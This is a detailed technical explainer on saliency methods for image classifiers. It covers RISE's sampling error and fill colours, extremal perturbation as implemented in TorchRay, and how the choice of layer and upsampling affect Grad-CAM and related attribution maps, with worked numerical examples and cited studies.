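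TorchRay also leaves out the division by E[M], so with its default settings the values are half as large as the formula gives. This does not affect the heatmap, but a mistake in the documentation could. The documentation describes the probability setting as the chance of hiding a cell, while the code uses it as the chance of keeping one. The two are the same at 0.5, but a user who sets 0.1 to hide a tenth of the picture will hide nine tenths of it.

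### A high floor and little relief

Every value in a RISE map is an average score, even at pixels the network ignores. Whether a patch of irrelevant grass is visible makes no difference to the score, so its value is the average over all masks. Suppose that average is 0.30, and the masks that keep the dog's face visible average 0.36. The map then ranges from 0.30 to 0.36, a difference of only 0.06, which is one fifth of the lowest value.

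In *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models*, Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues (2020) report map values from 0.016 to 0.023 for one road sign and from 0.375 to 0.550 for another. The least important pixel of the second sign therefore had about sixteen times the value of the most important pixel of the first. Min-max scaling hides this difference because it rescales each map by its own minimum and maximum.

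Hatakeyama and colleagues remove the floor by subtracting the average score when the pixel is hidden. In the dog example, the face has an average score of 0.36 when visible. Its average when hidden must be 0.24, because the two average 0.30, so its new value is 0.12. The grass gets 0. A negative value now means that showing an area lowers the score, as it did for the area around the necktie in a picture that the network labelled "suit".

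This correction, which they call debiasing, only shifts and rescales the map. Rearranging their formula shows that it subtracts the average score over all masks from every pixel of the ordinary map, then divides the result by one minus the keep probability. The two heatmaps are therefore identical after min-max scaling. The benefit of debiasing is a meaningful zero, which is lost if the plotting function rescales the map. *RISEStack*, from another explanation toolkit, XAITK, uses the debiased version by default.

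### How large the sampling error is

The average of n independent values is typically off by their standard deviation divided by the square root of n. For a RISE map, n is the number of masks that keep the pixel, about half the total. If the scores of the masked pictures have a standard deviation of 0.2, the error is about

- 0.2 / √4,000 = 0.003 with 8,000 masks
- 0.2 / √500 = 0.009 with 1,000 masks.

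These errors are 5 and 15 per cent of the relief of 0.06. The second case is realistic, since DIANNA's *Source code for rise_image* sets a default of 1,000 masks on an 8 by 8 grid. The highest point of a map is more prone to error than a typical pixel. Among 49 cells with independent errors, the largest error is usually about 2.2 standard errors above zero. With 1,000 masks, that is 0.02, or a third of the relief.

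The true error is somewhat larger because RISE divides by the expected number of masks that keep a pixel rather than the actual number. If 4,045 of 8,000 masks keep a patch of grass instead of the expected 4,000, which is an ordinary deviation, the patch's value rises by about 1 per cent of the floor whatever the scores were. Including this effect raises the errors to about 0.0046 and 0.013 for masks made only of zeros and ones. Real masks also contain intermediate values, which bring the errors back down to roughly 0.0035 and 0.010.

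The fixed divisor distorts the map most when hiding parts of the picture barely changes the score. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) describes such cases, in which RISE returned almost the same map for every picture. That map is the average of the random masks, which is slightly brighter where more cells happened to be kept. TorchRay's fixed seed would reproduce it each time. Dividing each pixel's sum by the total of its own mask values would instead give a flat map, which is correct when no region matters.

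Sampling error is also hard to spot. Neighbouring pixels share most of their masks, so their errors are correlated and form smooth blobs that look like real features. Running TorchRay twice with the same seed returns the same map, so the user has to compare maps from different seeds to reveal these errors.

Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, ran RISE three times on each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures with ResNet50. Each run used an independent set of 32,768 masks, four times the original number. Only 389 pictures gave maps that agreed to within a set distance. The exact count means little because they placed the threshold at the peak of the histogram of distances, where a small shift would change the result for many pictures. Individual examples are more informative. One picture of several goldfish gave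 three different maps at a keep probability of 0.5, and at 0.1 the maps agreed only as the number of masks approached 32,768.

Brunke and colleagues suggest that with half the picture visible, at least one goldfish nearly always shows. A simplified example supports this. Suppose there are four fish, each inside one cell of the mask grid, and the network gives a score of 1 if it sees any fish and 0 otherwise. At a keep probability of 0.5, at least one fish is visible in 15 of 16 masks on average, so background pixels get an expected importance of 0.94 and fish pixels get 1, a difference of only 0.06. With 8,000 masks, RISE adds errors of about 0.01 just by dividing by the expected number of masks that show a pixel instead of the actual number. At a keep probability of 0.1, the expected importance of background pixels drops to 0.34, and the difference grows to 0.66.

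Petsiuk and colleagues also repeated their experiments three times, and took the small variation in pointing-game accuracy, at most about 0.6 percentage points, as a sign of robustness. Both findings can be true, because accuracy averaged over thousands of pictures can be steady even when many individual maps vary between runs. Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that some maps are noisy, especially when a picture contains objects of different sizes.

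Another possible check is to compare the map with one from an unrelated method. *GeoXplain* (Koprolin, Trentini et al., 2026) adapted RISE to Microsoft's weather model Aurora. For a humidity forecast over Zurich, RISE highlighted similar regions to integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real one. Random blobs would probably not match another method's map, so the agreement is some evidence against sampling error, but only for that one forecast.

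### Credit for the neighbours

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for explaining models that read tissue images, lists unbiased estimation among the strengths of RISE. The estimate is unbiased for the average score when a pixel is visible, but that average does not isolate the pixel's own contribution. A blade of grass beside the dog's nose is visible in mostly the same masks as the nose, so most of the high scores the nose produces also count toward the grass. Using more masks makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the credit the grass gets from the nose.

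The way RISE builds its masks determines how much its maps blur. With cells of 32 pixels, the mask values of two pixels in the same row have a correlation of 0.72 if they are 16 pixels apart, 0.25 at 32 pixels and 0 at 64. Even if the class score depended on a single pixel, the map would show a blob about 46 pixels wide at half its peak value. A bird 16 pixels across in the sky would appear as a bright region at least six times its area, and most of that region would be sky.

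A finer grid narrows the blob but makes the sampling error worse. Going from 7 to 14 cells per side gives each cell a quarter of the area. If the evidence is spread evenly over a large object, each cell also carries a quarter of the evidence, and the relief falls to a quarter. Keeping the error in proportion then takes 16 times as many masks, or 128,000 instead of 8,000. Sakowicz (2022) found the same trade-off in practice in *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods*. Grids with fewer than 6 cells per side settled quickly but gave imprecise maps, while grids with more than 12 gave noisy maps unless the number of masks exceeded 10,000. Small cells also rarely leave a whole feature visible, particularly when the keep probability is low.

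*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) tested whether finer grids help with defects in photographs of manufactured goods. It scored the maps with a deletion test, which removes pixels in order of importance; lower scores are better. Going from 8 to 16 cells per side worsened the scores of all four networks, most of all a small vision transformer, whose score rose from 0.656 to 0.989. Scores at 32 cells were better than at 16, but only one network, a ResNet, did clearly better than at 8. A finer grid alone is therefore not a reliable fix, but the experiment did not vary the number of masks, so it cannot separate the effect of grid size from that of noise. It also used 200 pictures for the coarse grid and only 50 for the finer ones.

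### What fills the hidden area

In TorchRay's implementation of RISE, hidden pixels become the average colour of ImageNet, a warm grey, although descriptions of RISE often say they are blacked out. TorchRay multiplies the mask with an image whose colours are already standardised, so a value of zero represents that average. Zero would be black only for a network that takes unstandardised pixels.

The fill matters most for small objects. If a mask with a black fill hides a small black bird in a pale sky, the bird changes little apart from its outline, but the sky around it turns black. The mask cell is larger than the bird, so the score may drop because the bird is gone, the sky is gone or a dark patch has appeared. The map assigns all three effects to the same place.

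Brunke and colleagues filled the masked areas with black, grey, white, the average colour or a heavy blur. In one picture, changing the fill moved the highlighted area from a bird's left wing to its feet. In another, it changed the number of people highlighted. They used only pictures whose maps had already agreed between runs, so sampling error is unlikely to explain these differences. Nothing in the method determines which fill is right.

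### Later variants

Hatakeyama and colleagues' MC-RISE measures the effect of the fill colour by hiding cells with red, green, blue, white or black at random and producing one map per colour. When a network mistook a "priority road" sign for "no vehicles", the maps showed that painting the sign's centre red would have raised the score for the correct class. MC-RISE also beat RISE on a deletion test, with 0.020 against 0.063 for road signs on ResNet50. Part of that lead comes from the test, which paints each removed pixel in the colour that the MC-RISE maps mark as most damaging, while an ordinary RISE map has no colour information. The user still has to choose the candidate colours, so *Randomized Channel-pass Mask for Channel-wise Explanation of Black-box Models* (Hachiya and Nisawa, 2024) instead uses random masks that let through individual colour channels of the original picture.

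Sakowicz replaced the square cells with irregular polygons, generated in many random layouts. On ImageNet, this improved the deletion and insertion scores modestly but consistently, while pointing-game accuracy rose only when the cells were large. For vision transformers, the pathology review describes Transformer Input Sampling, which drops tokens instead of dimming pixels and so avoids having to choose a fill colour.

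Object detectors need a different mask weight because they output a list of boxes rather than one score per class. *Black Box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, 2021) presents D-RISE, which weights each mask by how closely the detections on the masked image match the detection being explained.

HSIC attribution reduces the computation needed by measuring the statistical dependence between each region's visibility and the score. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) describes it as more efficient than averaging random masks. The original RISE method is still the usual point of comparison, and Nishankar and colleagues ran that version in their 2026 benchmark.

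## How extremal perturbation finds the region that matters

Extremal perturbation searches for a single mask that keeps a region of fixed area sharp and blurs the rest of the image, whereas RISE averages thousands of random masks. It developed from an earlier method that balanced the size of the region against the classifier's score.

### Score, size and smoothness in one sum

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, describe two games. The deletion game looks for the smallest region whose removal makes the score collapse. The preservation game looks for the smallest region that keeps the score high when everything else is gone. With all its terms, the preservation game maximises

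score of the masked picture − λ × size of the mask − β × roughness of the mask.

The size is the sum of the mask values, and the roughness is the sum of the differences between neighbouring values. The user sets the weights λ and β. The 2017 method used the class probability as the score.

Anyone can check such a mask by editing the picture. In one picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the deletion mask covered a spoon more than the jar of sauce. Hiding the spoon did lower the probability of "chocolate sauce" more than hiding the jar. Fong and Vedaldi suspect that ImageNet's pictures of chocolate sauce contain more spoons than jars.

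The weakness of this method is that the best mask depends on the weights. Suppose one mask keeps 10 per cent of the picture and gives a probability of 0.80, while an equally smooth one keeps 20 per cent and gives 0.95. If size is measured as a fraction and its weight λ is 1, the totals are 0.70 and 0.75, so the larger mask wins. If λ is 2, they are 0.60 and 0.55, so the smaller one wins. Neither weight is more correct, because there is no standard for how much probability a given area is worth. Fong and Vedaldi used a size weight of 0.0001 for most of their heatmaps and 0.001 when testing how well the maps located objects.

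### Fixing the area

In 2019, Fong and colleagues removed mask size from the sum being optimized. For a chosen area a, they look for the mask that gives the highest class score among all sufficiently smooth masks of that area. Because all the candidates are the same size, doubling every class score no longer changes which mask is chosen.

To choose the area, extremal perturbation computes masks for 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of the picture. The chosen area, a*, is that of the smallest mask whose score reaches a set level, normally the score of the unaltered picture. Suppose the picture scores 12, and the masks for 5, 10 and 20 per cent score 7, 10 and 13. Then a* is 20 per cent. If 80 per cent of the original score were enough, the level would be 9.6 and a* 10 per cent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) credits the area constraint with avoiding the sensitivity to λ. The user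 still has to choose a level, but a reader can understand what that choice means.

TorchRay's function leaves the search for a* to the user. By default, it returns one mask, for an area of 0.1 of the image, whatever its score. It also returns the score at every step, which the user must check to see whether that area was enough.

### Measuring area by sorting

Gradients cannot adjust a mask made only of zeros and ones, so the search allows values in between. The sum of the mask's values is then a poor measure of the region it selects. The masks (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1, 0.6, 0.0) both add up to 1.6, but the first blurs the whole picture evenly and the second comes close to selecting two pixels out of four.

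Fong and colleagues sort the mask values from low to high and compare them with an ideal mask of the right area. For the second mask and an area of 0.5:

| | Lowest | | | Highest | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted mask | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | |
| Ideal mask | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| Squared difference | 0 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.18 |

The area loss is 0.18, compared with 1.04 for the even mask, so the loss is lower for masks that are nearly binary as well as the right size. The gradient can pass through the sorting step because the backward pass returns each derivative to the pixel its value came from (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019, *Supplementary Materials for “Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks”*). Here, the pixel at 0.6 moves towards 1 and the pixel at 0.1 moves towards 0.

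Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.extremal_perturbation* averages the squared differences, which turns 0.18 into 0.045, and multiplies the result by a weight that starts at 300. The weight grows by 0.35 per cent at each step and ends near 4,900. Fong and colleagues argue that such a large weight has little effect on which mask is selected, because it only enforces the mask's area.

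The code also measures the mask's area as a share of a canvas larger than the picture. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a margin on every side brings the canvas to 260 by 260. A tenth of that canvas is 6,760 pixels, or 13.5 per cent of the visible picture. A mask captioned "10 per cent" can therefore show about a third more of the picture than it should, which matters if the comparison gives other methods exactly 10 per cent.

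### From a coarse grid to a blurred picture

The search adjusts a grid of 32 by 32 numbers, spaced 7 pixels apart. Each number produces a soft-edged disc in the full-size mask, and the discs overlap. Averaging the overlapping values would lower the mask below 1 even where one disc has a value of 1. Taking the largest value would avoid that, but only the disc with that value would receive a gradient.

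The smooth maximum, a compromise between the two, is a weighted average in which each value f has weight exp(f / T). With T = 1, the values 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 give 0.60, not far above their plain average of 0.5. TorchRay uses T = 1/20, which gives 0.8999, close to the maximum of 0.9, while the other discs still receive a small gradient.

The discs limit how fine a region can be. With TorchRay's settings, one fully active grid point makes a patch about 46 pixels wide at half its peak value, as wide as the blob RISE produces around a single important pixel. Extremal perturbation's maps look sharper than RISE's, but neither method can isolate a small eye or a thin leg.

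The mask then sets the amount of blur at each pixel. TorchRay prepares eight copies of the picture, blurred with a Gaussian filter whose width falls in equal steps from 20 pixels to 0, and blends the two copies nearest to the mask value. At a mask value of 0.9, for example, the result is 70 per cent of a copy blurred by 2.9 pixels and 30 per cent of the original. Fong and colleagues call this stack of copies a perturbation pyramid. Preparing it once takes much less computation than blurring the picture again at every step.

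The whole search runs as follows.

1. Set all 1,024 grid values to 1, which keeps the entire picture.
2. Build the smooth mask and use it to blend the blurred copies.
3. Mirror the masked picture on every second step, so that the region has to work in both orientations.
4. Run the network, and subtract the weighted area loss from the class score.
5. Backpropagate the result to the grid, and change the grid slightly in the direction that raises it.
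6. Increase the area weight and repeat, for 800 steps in all.

In *Extremal Contours*, Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues (2025) timed the method at about 6 seconds per picture on a consumer graphics card, compared with 0.02 seconds for a variant of Grad-CAM.

### Keeping, deleting or both

Facebook Research provide three variants. "Preserve", the default, maximises the score when only the region is sharp. "Delete" minimises the score when only the region is blurred. "Dual" maximises the difference between those two scores.

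The preserve, delete and dual variants can give different answers for the same network. Suppose the network scores 10 when a dog's head or tail is visible and 2 when neither is, and each part covers 5 per cent of the picture. At an area of 5 per cent, "preserve" can select either part and reach 10, but "delete" cannot lower the score because the other part remains visible. At 10 per cent, "delete" selects both parts and the score drops to 2. The dual variant also selects both, for a difference of 8 between the scores with them preserved and deleted. The network may therefore respond to the tail even when a preservation mask selects only the head.

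The user can also replace the plain score of the chosen class with the contrastive reward, which is that score minus the highest score of any other class. In the picture of the dog and the cat, suppose the dog is the chosen class and both animals score 10. Blurring the cat lowers its score to 3 and leaves the dog's at 10. Under the plain score, a mask that keeps both animals sharp ties at 10 with one that keeps only the dog. Under the contrastive reward, the first mask gets 0 and the second gets 7. The dog-and-cat demonstration in TorchRay's documentation loads the contrastive reward. If the resulting masks separate the animals better than the gradient maps do, part of the reason may be that the masks explain a difference between classes, while the gradient maps explain one score.

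### Does a larger region score higher?

Fong and colleagues expected that hiding evidence could only lower the score, so larger masks, which reveal more of the image, should score at least as high as smaller ones. This held for every pair of areas below a* in 98.45 per cent of ImageNet's validation images. Because the search starts afresh for each area, it could easily have settled on a worse region for a larger mask. The result is good evidence that this seldom happens, and that revealing more of the image within this range usually raises the score.

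However, many pictures probably passed without a real test. When a* is 5 or 10 per cent, the usual six areas include fewer than two areas smaller than a*, so there is nothing to compare. This is true of 16 of the 44 validation pictures whose growing masks appear in the supplement. If those 44 are typical, the pass rate among pictures that could have failed is still high, at about 97.6 per cent.

Stopping at a* also leaves out the range where the expectation is most likely to fail. By definition, the mask at a* scores at least as high as the whole picture. If it scores higher, the score must drop at some point as the area grows from a* to 100 per cent. In Fong and colleagues' porcupine example, about 15 per cent of the picture scored higher than the whole picture.

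### Patterns that are not evidence

The porcupine result has two possible explanations. Blurring may have removed something that counted against "porcupine", or a sharp patch surrounded by blur may excite the network in a way that no ordinary photograph does. The score alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

The second possibility is a serious risk for any method that optimises a mask. In 2017, Fong and Vedaldi found that an unrestricted search exploits quirks of the network. One deletion mask had swirls along the rim of a cup, and another added sharp shapes to the sky when it should have covered a pole. Both stopped the network from recognising the object without showing what the network normally uses. Fong and Vedaldi responded with coarser masks, a penalty on roughness and small random shifts of the picture during the search. The 2019 method replaces the penalty with a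 guarantee that, in its exact form, the mask cannot change faster from pixel to pixel than the discs it is built from.

Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, tested this protection on 500 ImageNet pictures by counting the edges that appeared in the masked picture but not in the original. Unrestricted masks created many such edges, including a whole barn that was not in the original, while the 2019 masks created almost none. This is strong evidence that the 2019 masks do not draw in shapes, but weaker evidence about subtler effects of the blur, because a mask that changes slowly cannot draw a sharp edge.

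Smoothness has a drawback, which Kolek and colleagues illustrate with a picture of a child playing a harp. A smooth mask cannot separate the strings from the child behind them. Their method, ShearletX, masks the edges and textures that make up the picture. It keeps the harp without the child, but takes about five times as long.

Karimzadeh and colleagues restrict the mask further, to a single closed curve around a centre, described by 13 numbers instead of TorchRay's 1,024. A single curve cannot break into fragments or form speckle, but it fits long, thin objects badly. By default, the method preserves the network's internal description of the whole picture rather than a class score, so it does not produce separate regions for the dog and the cat. Their evidence that the method is more faithful is weak. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, the main results give its faithfulness score as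 0.045, but the appendix gives −0.033, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

### What the blur leaves behind

A preservation mask shows which region is enough for the network to recognize the object when the rest of the picture is blurred. That region may not be enough on its own. Blurring the sea around a boat, for example, removes the waves but leaves a large blue area. If the network uses blue water as evidence for "boat", the mask can leave out the water because the blur preserves its color.

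Fong and Vedaldi checked whether their deletion masks depended on the fill. They simplified the masks, applied them to 5,000 ImageNet pictures and filled the hidden regions with blur, noise or a constant colour. The class probability fell quickly under all three, so regions found with blur also matter under other fills. A new search with another fill might still choose different regions. The test also covered only deletion, whereas the 2019 method by default preserves a region and hides the rest.

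TorchRay offers a second fill, which its documentation calls "fade to black", but as with RISE, the hidden area in the demonstration turns a warm grey because the colours are standardised. To test how a black fill affects the mask, a user would have to change the code.

*What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) addresses the colour problem with a method called SEAMS. It fills the hidden area with a mixture of a blurred copy of the picture and a heavily distorted one (warped, flipped and recoloured), so that leftover colours and textures are a less reliable guide. SEAMS also learns the size of the region by adding a penalty for size to the error in the preserved output. The user no longer has to choose an area, but the method brings back the weighting between size and error that Fong and colleagues had removed.

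*Don't Just Look, Intervene* (2026) uses an image generator to fill the hidden region with plausible content, on the grounds that blur can leave the region's meaning intact and a flat colour can add a new one. Kolek and colleagues had considered this approach and rejected it. If a dog's body is left visible and the generator paints the head back in, the network can still use the head to recognise the dog, even though the mask omits it. Realistic fills reduce the risk that the network responds to unnatural features of the altered image, but they make it harder to know what information has been removed. No fill avoids both problems, so a mask is hard to interpret without knowing which fill was used.

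### One region among several

Fong and colleagues state that no mask smaller than the one at a* gives an equally high score. This would follow if the search always found the best mask and tried every area. But a gradient search can stop at a local optimum, a mask that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere. The area loss may make this more likely, because it pushes up whichever pixels are already highest, with growing force. And if a* is 20 per cent, the search has not tried any area between 10 and 20 per cent. A user can conclude only that this search, over smooth masks of six sizes, did not find a smaller mask that scored as high.

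Running TorchRay again does not show whether the mask is a poor local optimum, because two runs should agree apart from rounding. The function always starts from the same grid. According to the documentation, it mirrors the picture at random, but the code does so on every second step. A real test would need different starting grids, and the function has no setting for that.

In *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations*, Byra and Skibbe (2025) ran a version of this test with a related method. They replaced the grid with a small neural network that takes a pixel's coordinates and the desired area and returns the mask value. Different random starting weights sometimes led to masks in entirely separate places. They then searched for further masks while penalising overlap with the earlier ones. For one picture labelled "boat", five masks covered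 parts of the boat but also the water and the sky. Over 752 ImageNet pictures, the average share of the mask on the object fell from 68 per cent for the first mask to 42 per cent for the second and 30 per cent for the third.

This shows that the first mask can be one of several answers, and the method doesn't identify it as the one the network relied on. It does not prove that water alone is enough for "boat", because a blurred boat was still in the picture. More reassuringly, Karimzadeh and colleagues started their curve from nine positions, and it reached the same object each time. But a single curve can go wrong in far fewer ways than a grid of 1,024 numbers, so we can't infer much about such grids from this result.

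### A region without a ranking

The user chooses the size of the bright area in an extremal perturbation map. If they choose 10 per cent of the image, about 10 per cent will be bright, whether the network needed 3 per cent or 40 per cent. The map will also have a bright area of about the chosen size if the user asks about the class "tench" in a picture with no fish.

A mask from the 2019 method has the value 1 at nearly every pixel inside the region, so a single mask shows which parts are included but not whether the dog's nose matters more than its ear. The grey values at the border come from the soft edges of the discs. The 2017 masks were more graded, and Fong and Vedaldi used this to compare body parts in 3,558 animal pictures. On average, the eyes mattered more than the feet in all 76 classes.

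Comparing masks of several areas gives a rough ranking of the parts of an image, since a part that appears at 5 per cent presumably matters more than one that appears only at 20. But the method searches for each mask separately, and Byra and Skibbe point out that the chosen region can move from one area to the next. The dog's nose could be in the 5 per cent mask and missing from the 10 per cent mask. Fong and colleagues add up masks of several areas and smooth the total when they need a map with a highest point, as the pointing game requires. The resulting ranking depends on the choice of areas and the amount of smoothing as well as on the network.

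## Which layer is explained and at what resolution

Extremal perturbation blurs parts of the input image and measures the effect on the class score, so its mask reflects the whole network. Grad-CAM usually starts from the activations of the last convolutional layer, so its map reflects only the few layers that follow. The two maps often appear side by side, although Grad-CAM's reflects much less of the network.

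### How much of the network a map covers

Rao and colleagues express the difference by splitting the network into two parts:

f_full(x) = f_explain(f_pre(x)).

An attribution method explains f_explain and takes the output of f_pre as given. Guided backpropagation normally sends its signal down to the pixels, so f_pre does nothing and f_explain is the whole network. The same is true of RISE. In Grad-CAM's usual form, f_pre contains every convolutional layer, so it explains only the last three of VGG19's 19 layers with trainable weights. In ResNet152, it explains only the last of 152 layers and the averaging step before it.

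Suppose one channel of the last convolutional layer is active over a dog's ear and raises the bulldog score. Grad-CAM will highlight that place, but the map doesn't show whether the ear, the collar below it or the grass behind it activated the channel, because that happened in f_pre. In VGG16, each activation in this layer depends on a region up to 196 pixels wide, most of a 224-pixel picture, so drawing its value on a single block of 16 by 16 pixels is only a convention.

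Guided backpropagation passes through every layer and still gives nearly the same map for the dog and the cat, so covering the whole network does not make a map accurate.

### Four pictures in a grid

To compare methods at equal depth, Rao and colleagues arranged ImageNet pictures of four different classes in 2 by 2 grids. They used only pictures that the network had classified with a probability of at least 0.99, so that each cell would contain strong evidence for its own class and little for the other three. Each method produced one map per class. A good map for "bulldog" should be bright only in the bulldog's cell. The 500 grids gave 2,000 maps per method and setting.

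The grid score for cell i is

L_i = sum of positive values in cell i / sum of positive values in the whole map.

If the positive values in the four cells add up to 6, 2, 1 and 1, the first cell's score is 0.6. A map that divides the total evenly scores 0.25, and one that puts it all in the first cell scores 1. The score depends only on how the total divides among the cells, so a map can score 1 while highlighting the wrong part of the bulldog.

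Rao and colleagues tested twelve methods on VGG19 and ResNet152, applying each one at the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer. For the later layers, they treated the activations as the input, so RISE, for example, hid activations instead of pixels. They enlarged the coarser maps to the grid's full 448 by 448 pixels before scoring them.

Input times gradient, also called linear approximation, is usually applied to the pixels. Integrated gradients works the same way but averages the gradient along a path from a baseline input to the image. Both methods scored little better than a uniform map at the pixels, but about as well as Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer. Occlusion also scored about as well as Grad-CAM at that layer. Much of the apparent difference between a speckled input-times-gradient map and a tidy Grad-CAM map therefore comes from the choice of layer.

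On ResNet152, this agreement follows mostly from the architecture. After its last convolutional layer, the network only averages each channel over all positions and applies one linear layer, so the gradient is the same at every position. Grad-CAM's averaging then changes nothing, and its map equals input times gradient with the negative totals set to 0. The grid score ignores negative values, so this last step doesn't affect it. *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) points out this equivalence for networks of this kind. The VGG19 result is more informative, because its fully connected layers can treat each position differently.

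Some differences remained when methods were compared at the same layer. On ResNet152, the gradient method and guided backpropagation gave a constant score at the last layer because the gradient there is the same everywhere, which makes the map flat. RISE scored poorly at every layer.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the class score among the units of each layer, from the output back to the input, performed well at every layer. Rao and colleagues mainly used a configuration in which the convolutional layers pass on only positive contributions, as in excitation backpropagation. They suspect that this rule carries the signs from the last layer down to the pixels almost unchanged. When they gave positive contributions little or no extra weight, LRP performed poorly at the input. An LRP map at the pixels can therefore cover every layer and still get most of its layout from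 the last few.

*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) had already found the same pattern in two smaller networks, VGG11 and ResNet18, and the later study extended it to seven. Integrated gradients and input times gradient improved steadily with depth, while Grad-CAM did badly except at layers near the end of the network.

### A second copy that cannot matter

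A low grid score does not prove that a map is wrong, because the network processes all four pictures at once. If two cells contain different breeds of dog, the fur in one cell may raise the score for the other breed.

Rao and colleagues removed this ambiguity with a variant called DiFull. Each picture passes through the convolutional layers separately, and each cell has its own classifier. That classifier receives activations only from its own cell, so the other three cells cannot influence its score. The top-left and bottom-right cells contain different pictures of the same class, to test whether a method highlights features of the class even where the classifier has no access to them. The researchers built 1,000 of these grids and made maps for those two corners, again 2,000 per method.

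Integrated gradients and input times gradient scored almost perfectly, because the gradient in a disconnected cell is exactly zero. Grad-CAM at its usual layer highlighted both copies, because it uses one weight per channel for the whole grid. Suppose a channel has activations of 4, 0, 0 and 4 in the four cells, and gradients of 0.4, 0, 0 and 0. The average gradient is 0.1, so Grad-CAM gives 0.4, 0, 0 and 0.4, and the grid score is 0.5. Multiplying the activation by the gradient at each position instead gives 1.6, 0, 0 and 0, and a grid score of 1.

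In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) identified Grad-CAM's averaging step as the problem. Their alternative, HiResCAM, is linear approximation with a clamp. They also found that Grad-CAM often produces larger and smoother bright areas than HiResCAM.

A network with separate classifiers for each cell is artificial, so the fault might not appear in ordinary use. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, looked for it in a more natural network. They trained a VGG-like classifier whose first fully connected layer ignored the bottom 9 of the 14 rows of activations. As a result, the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24 per cent of the picture, had no effect on any class score. The classifier's top five guesses still included the right class for 87.0 per cent of ImageNet's validation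 pictures, compared with 90.4 per cent for a version without the blind area.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues then made two sets of 100 pictures, each showing two animals of the same class, one above the other, with the lower animal mainly in the blind area. For each map, they took the square root of the summed squared values in the blind area and divided it by the same quantity for the whole map. Grad-CAM averaged 0.227 on one set and 0.216 on the other. A flat map would score 0.49, so Grad-CAM put more weight on the upper animal, but it still put substantial weight on the lower one, even though the classifier does not use the blind area. HiResCAM scored 0.

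RISE did poorly in the disconnected grid because a pixel gets credit from other pixels that share its masks, even those in other cells. When the maps are averaged over the whole dataset, the right cell stands out for about half the pictures and the rest show noise. Rao and colleagues used only 1,000 masks, but 6,000 gave similar results in a subset of the experiments. The high floor of an ordinary RISE map also lowers the score. If the right cell averages 0.36 and the others 0.30, the grid score is only 0.29, even without sampling error.

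Passing the disconnected test is weaker evidence than failing it. Any method that multiplies by the gradient passes automatically, even if its values inside the right cell are noise. For LRP, the result can also depend on the network's implementation. Rao and colleagues inserted a layer with two extra units that collected the activations of the disconnected cells and cancelled each other out. The class scores stayed the same, but LRP's positive-only rule moved almost all of the attribution into the disconnected cells.

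### How a coarse map becomes a smooth one

Software usually enlarges a coarse map by bilinear interpolation, which fills in each pixel with a weighted average of the nearest grid values. If two neighbouring cells have values of 0.2 and 1.0 and their centres are 16 pixels apart, the enlarged map rises by 0.05 per pixel between them. The method computed only the two end values, although the slope between them looks like measured detail.

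A 14 by 14 map has one value per 256 pixels, and a 7 by 7 map, which many networks produce, has one per 1,024. The dog's ear and the collar next to it fall in the same cell, so the map cannot show that the ear counted for the class and the collar counted against it. Interpolation hides this limit by smoothing the steps between cells, but not always completely. Nishankar and colleagues traced the square blocks in some Grad-CAM maps to a 7 by 7 grid enlarged 32 times. The enlarged map's highest point stays at or next to the centre of a cell, so on a 7 by 7 grid it can move only in jumps of about 32 pixels.

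Enlargement can also put the edge of a map in the wrong place. In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' network, HiResCAM is correctly zero in the 9 unused rows of the grid. Once enlarged, it is blank over the bottom 61 per cent of the picture, although the network ignores only the bottom 24 per cent. Pixels between these two boundaries can affect the score because activations in the used rows depend on a wide area of the picture around them. Draelos and Carin's guarantee that HiResCAM highlights only locations the model used applies to grid cells, so blank pixels may still have been relevant.

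### Blurring a fine map

Grad-CAM may outperform pixel-level maps partly because its maps are coarser. To give other methods the same benefit, Rao and colleagues smoothed the maps from integrated gradients and input times gradient with Gaussian filters, each with a standard deviation of a quarter of its width. The widest filter was 257 pixels wide, with a standard deviation of about 64 pixels, and was applied to cells 224 pixels wide. With this filter on VGG19, integrated gradients scored higher at the input than Grad-CAM did at the last layer, even though integrated gradients covered the whole network.

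Blurring helps because neighbouring positive and negative values cancel. Suppose four neighbouring pixels in the correct cell have values of 3, −2, 2 and −1, and four in another cell have −3, 2, −2 and 1. The positive values add up to 5 in the correct cell and 3 in the other, so the correct cell's share of the positive total is 0.63. Averaging each group gives 0.5 and −0.5, which leaves only the correct cell with a positive value and raises its share to 1.

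The blur also has some justification beyond appearance. In a network of linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling, the input-times-gradient values add up to the class score, apart from constant terms. If the network mainly combines pixels that are close together, their sum over a region approximates that region's contribution to the score.

Rao and colleagues also checked whether blurred maps did well on the same pictures as Grad-CAM. They ranked the maps by grid score under each method and computed the correlation between the two rankings:

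| Map at the input | Network | No blur | K = 33 | K = 65 | K = 129 | K = 257 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | VGG19 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
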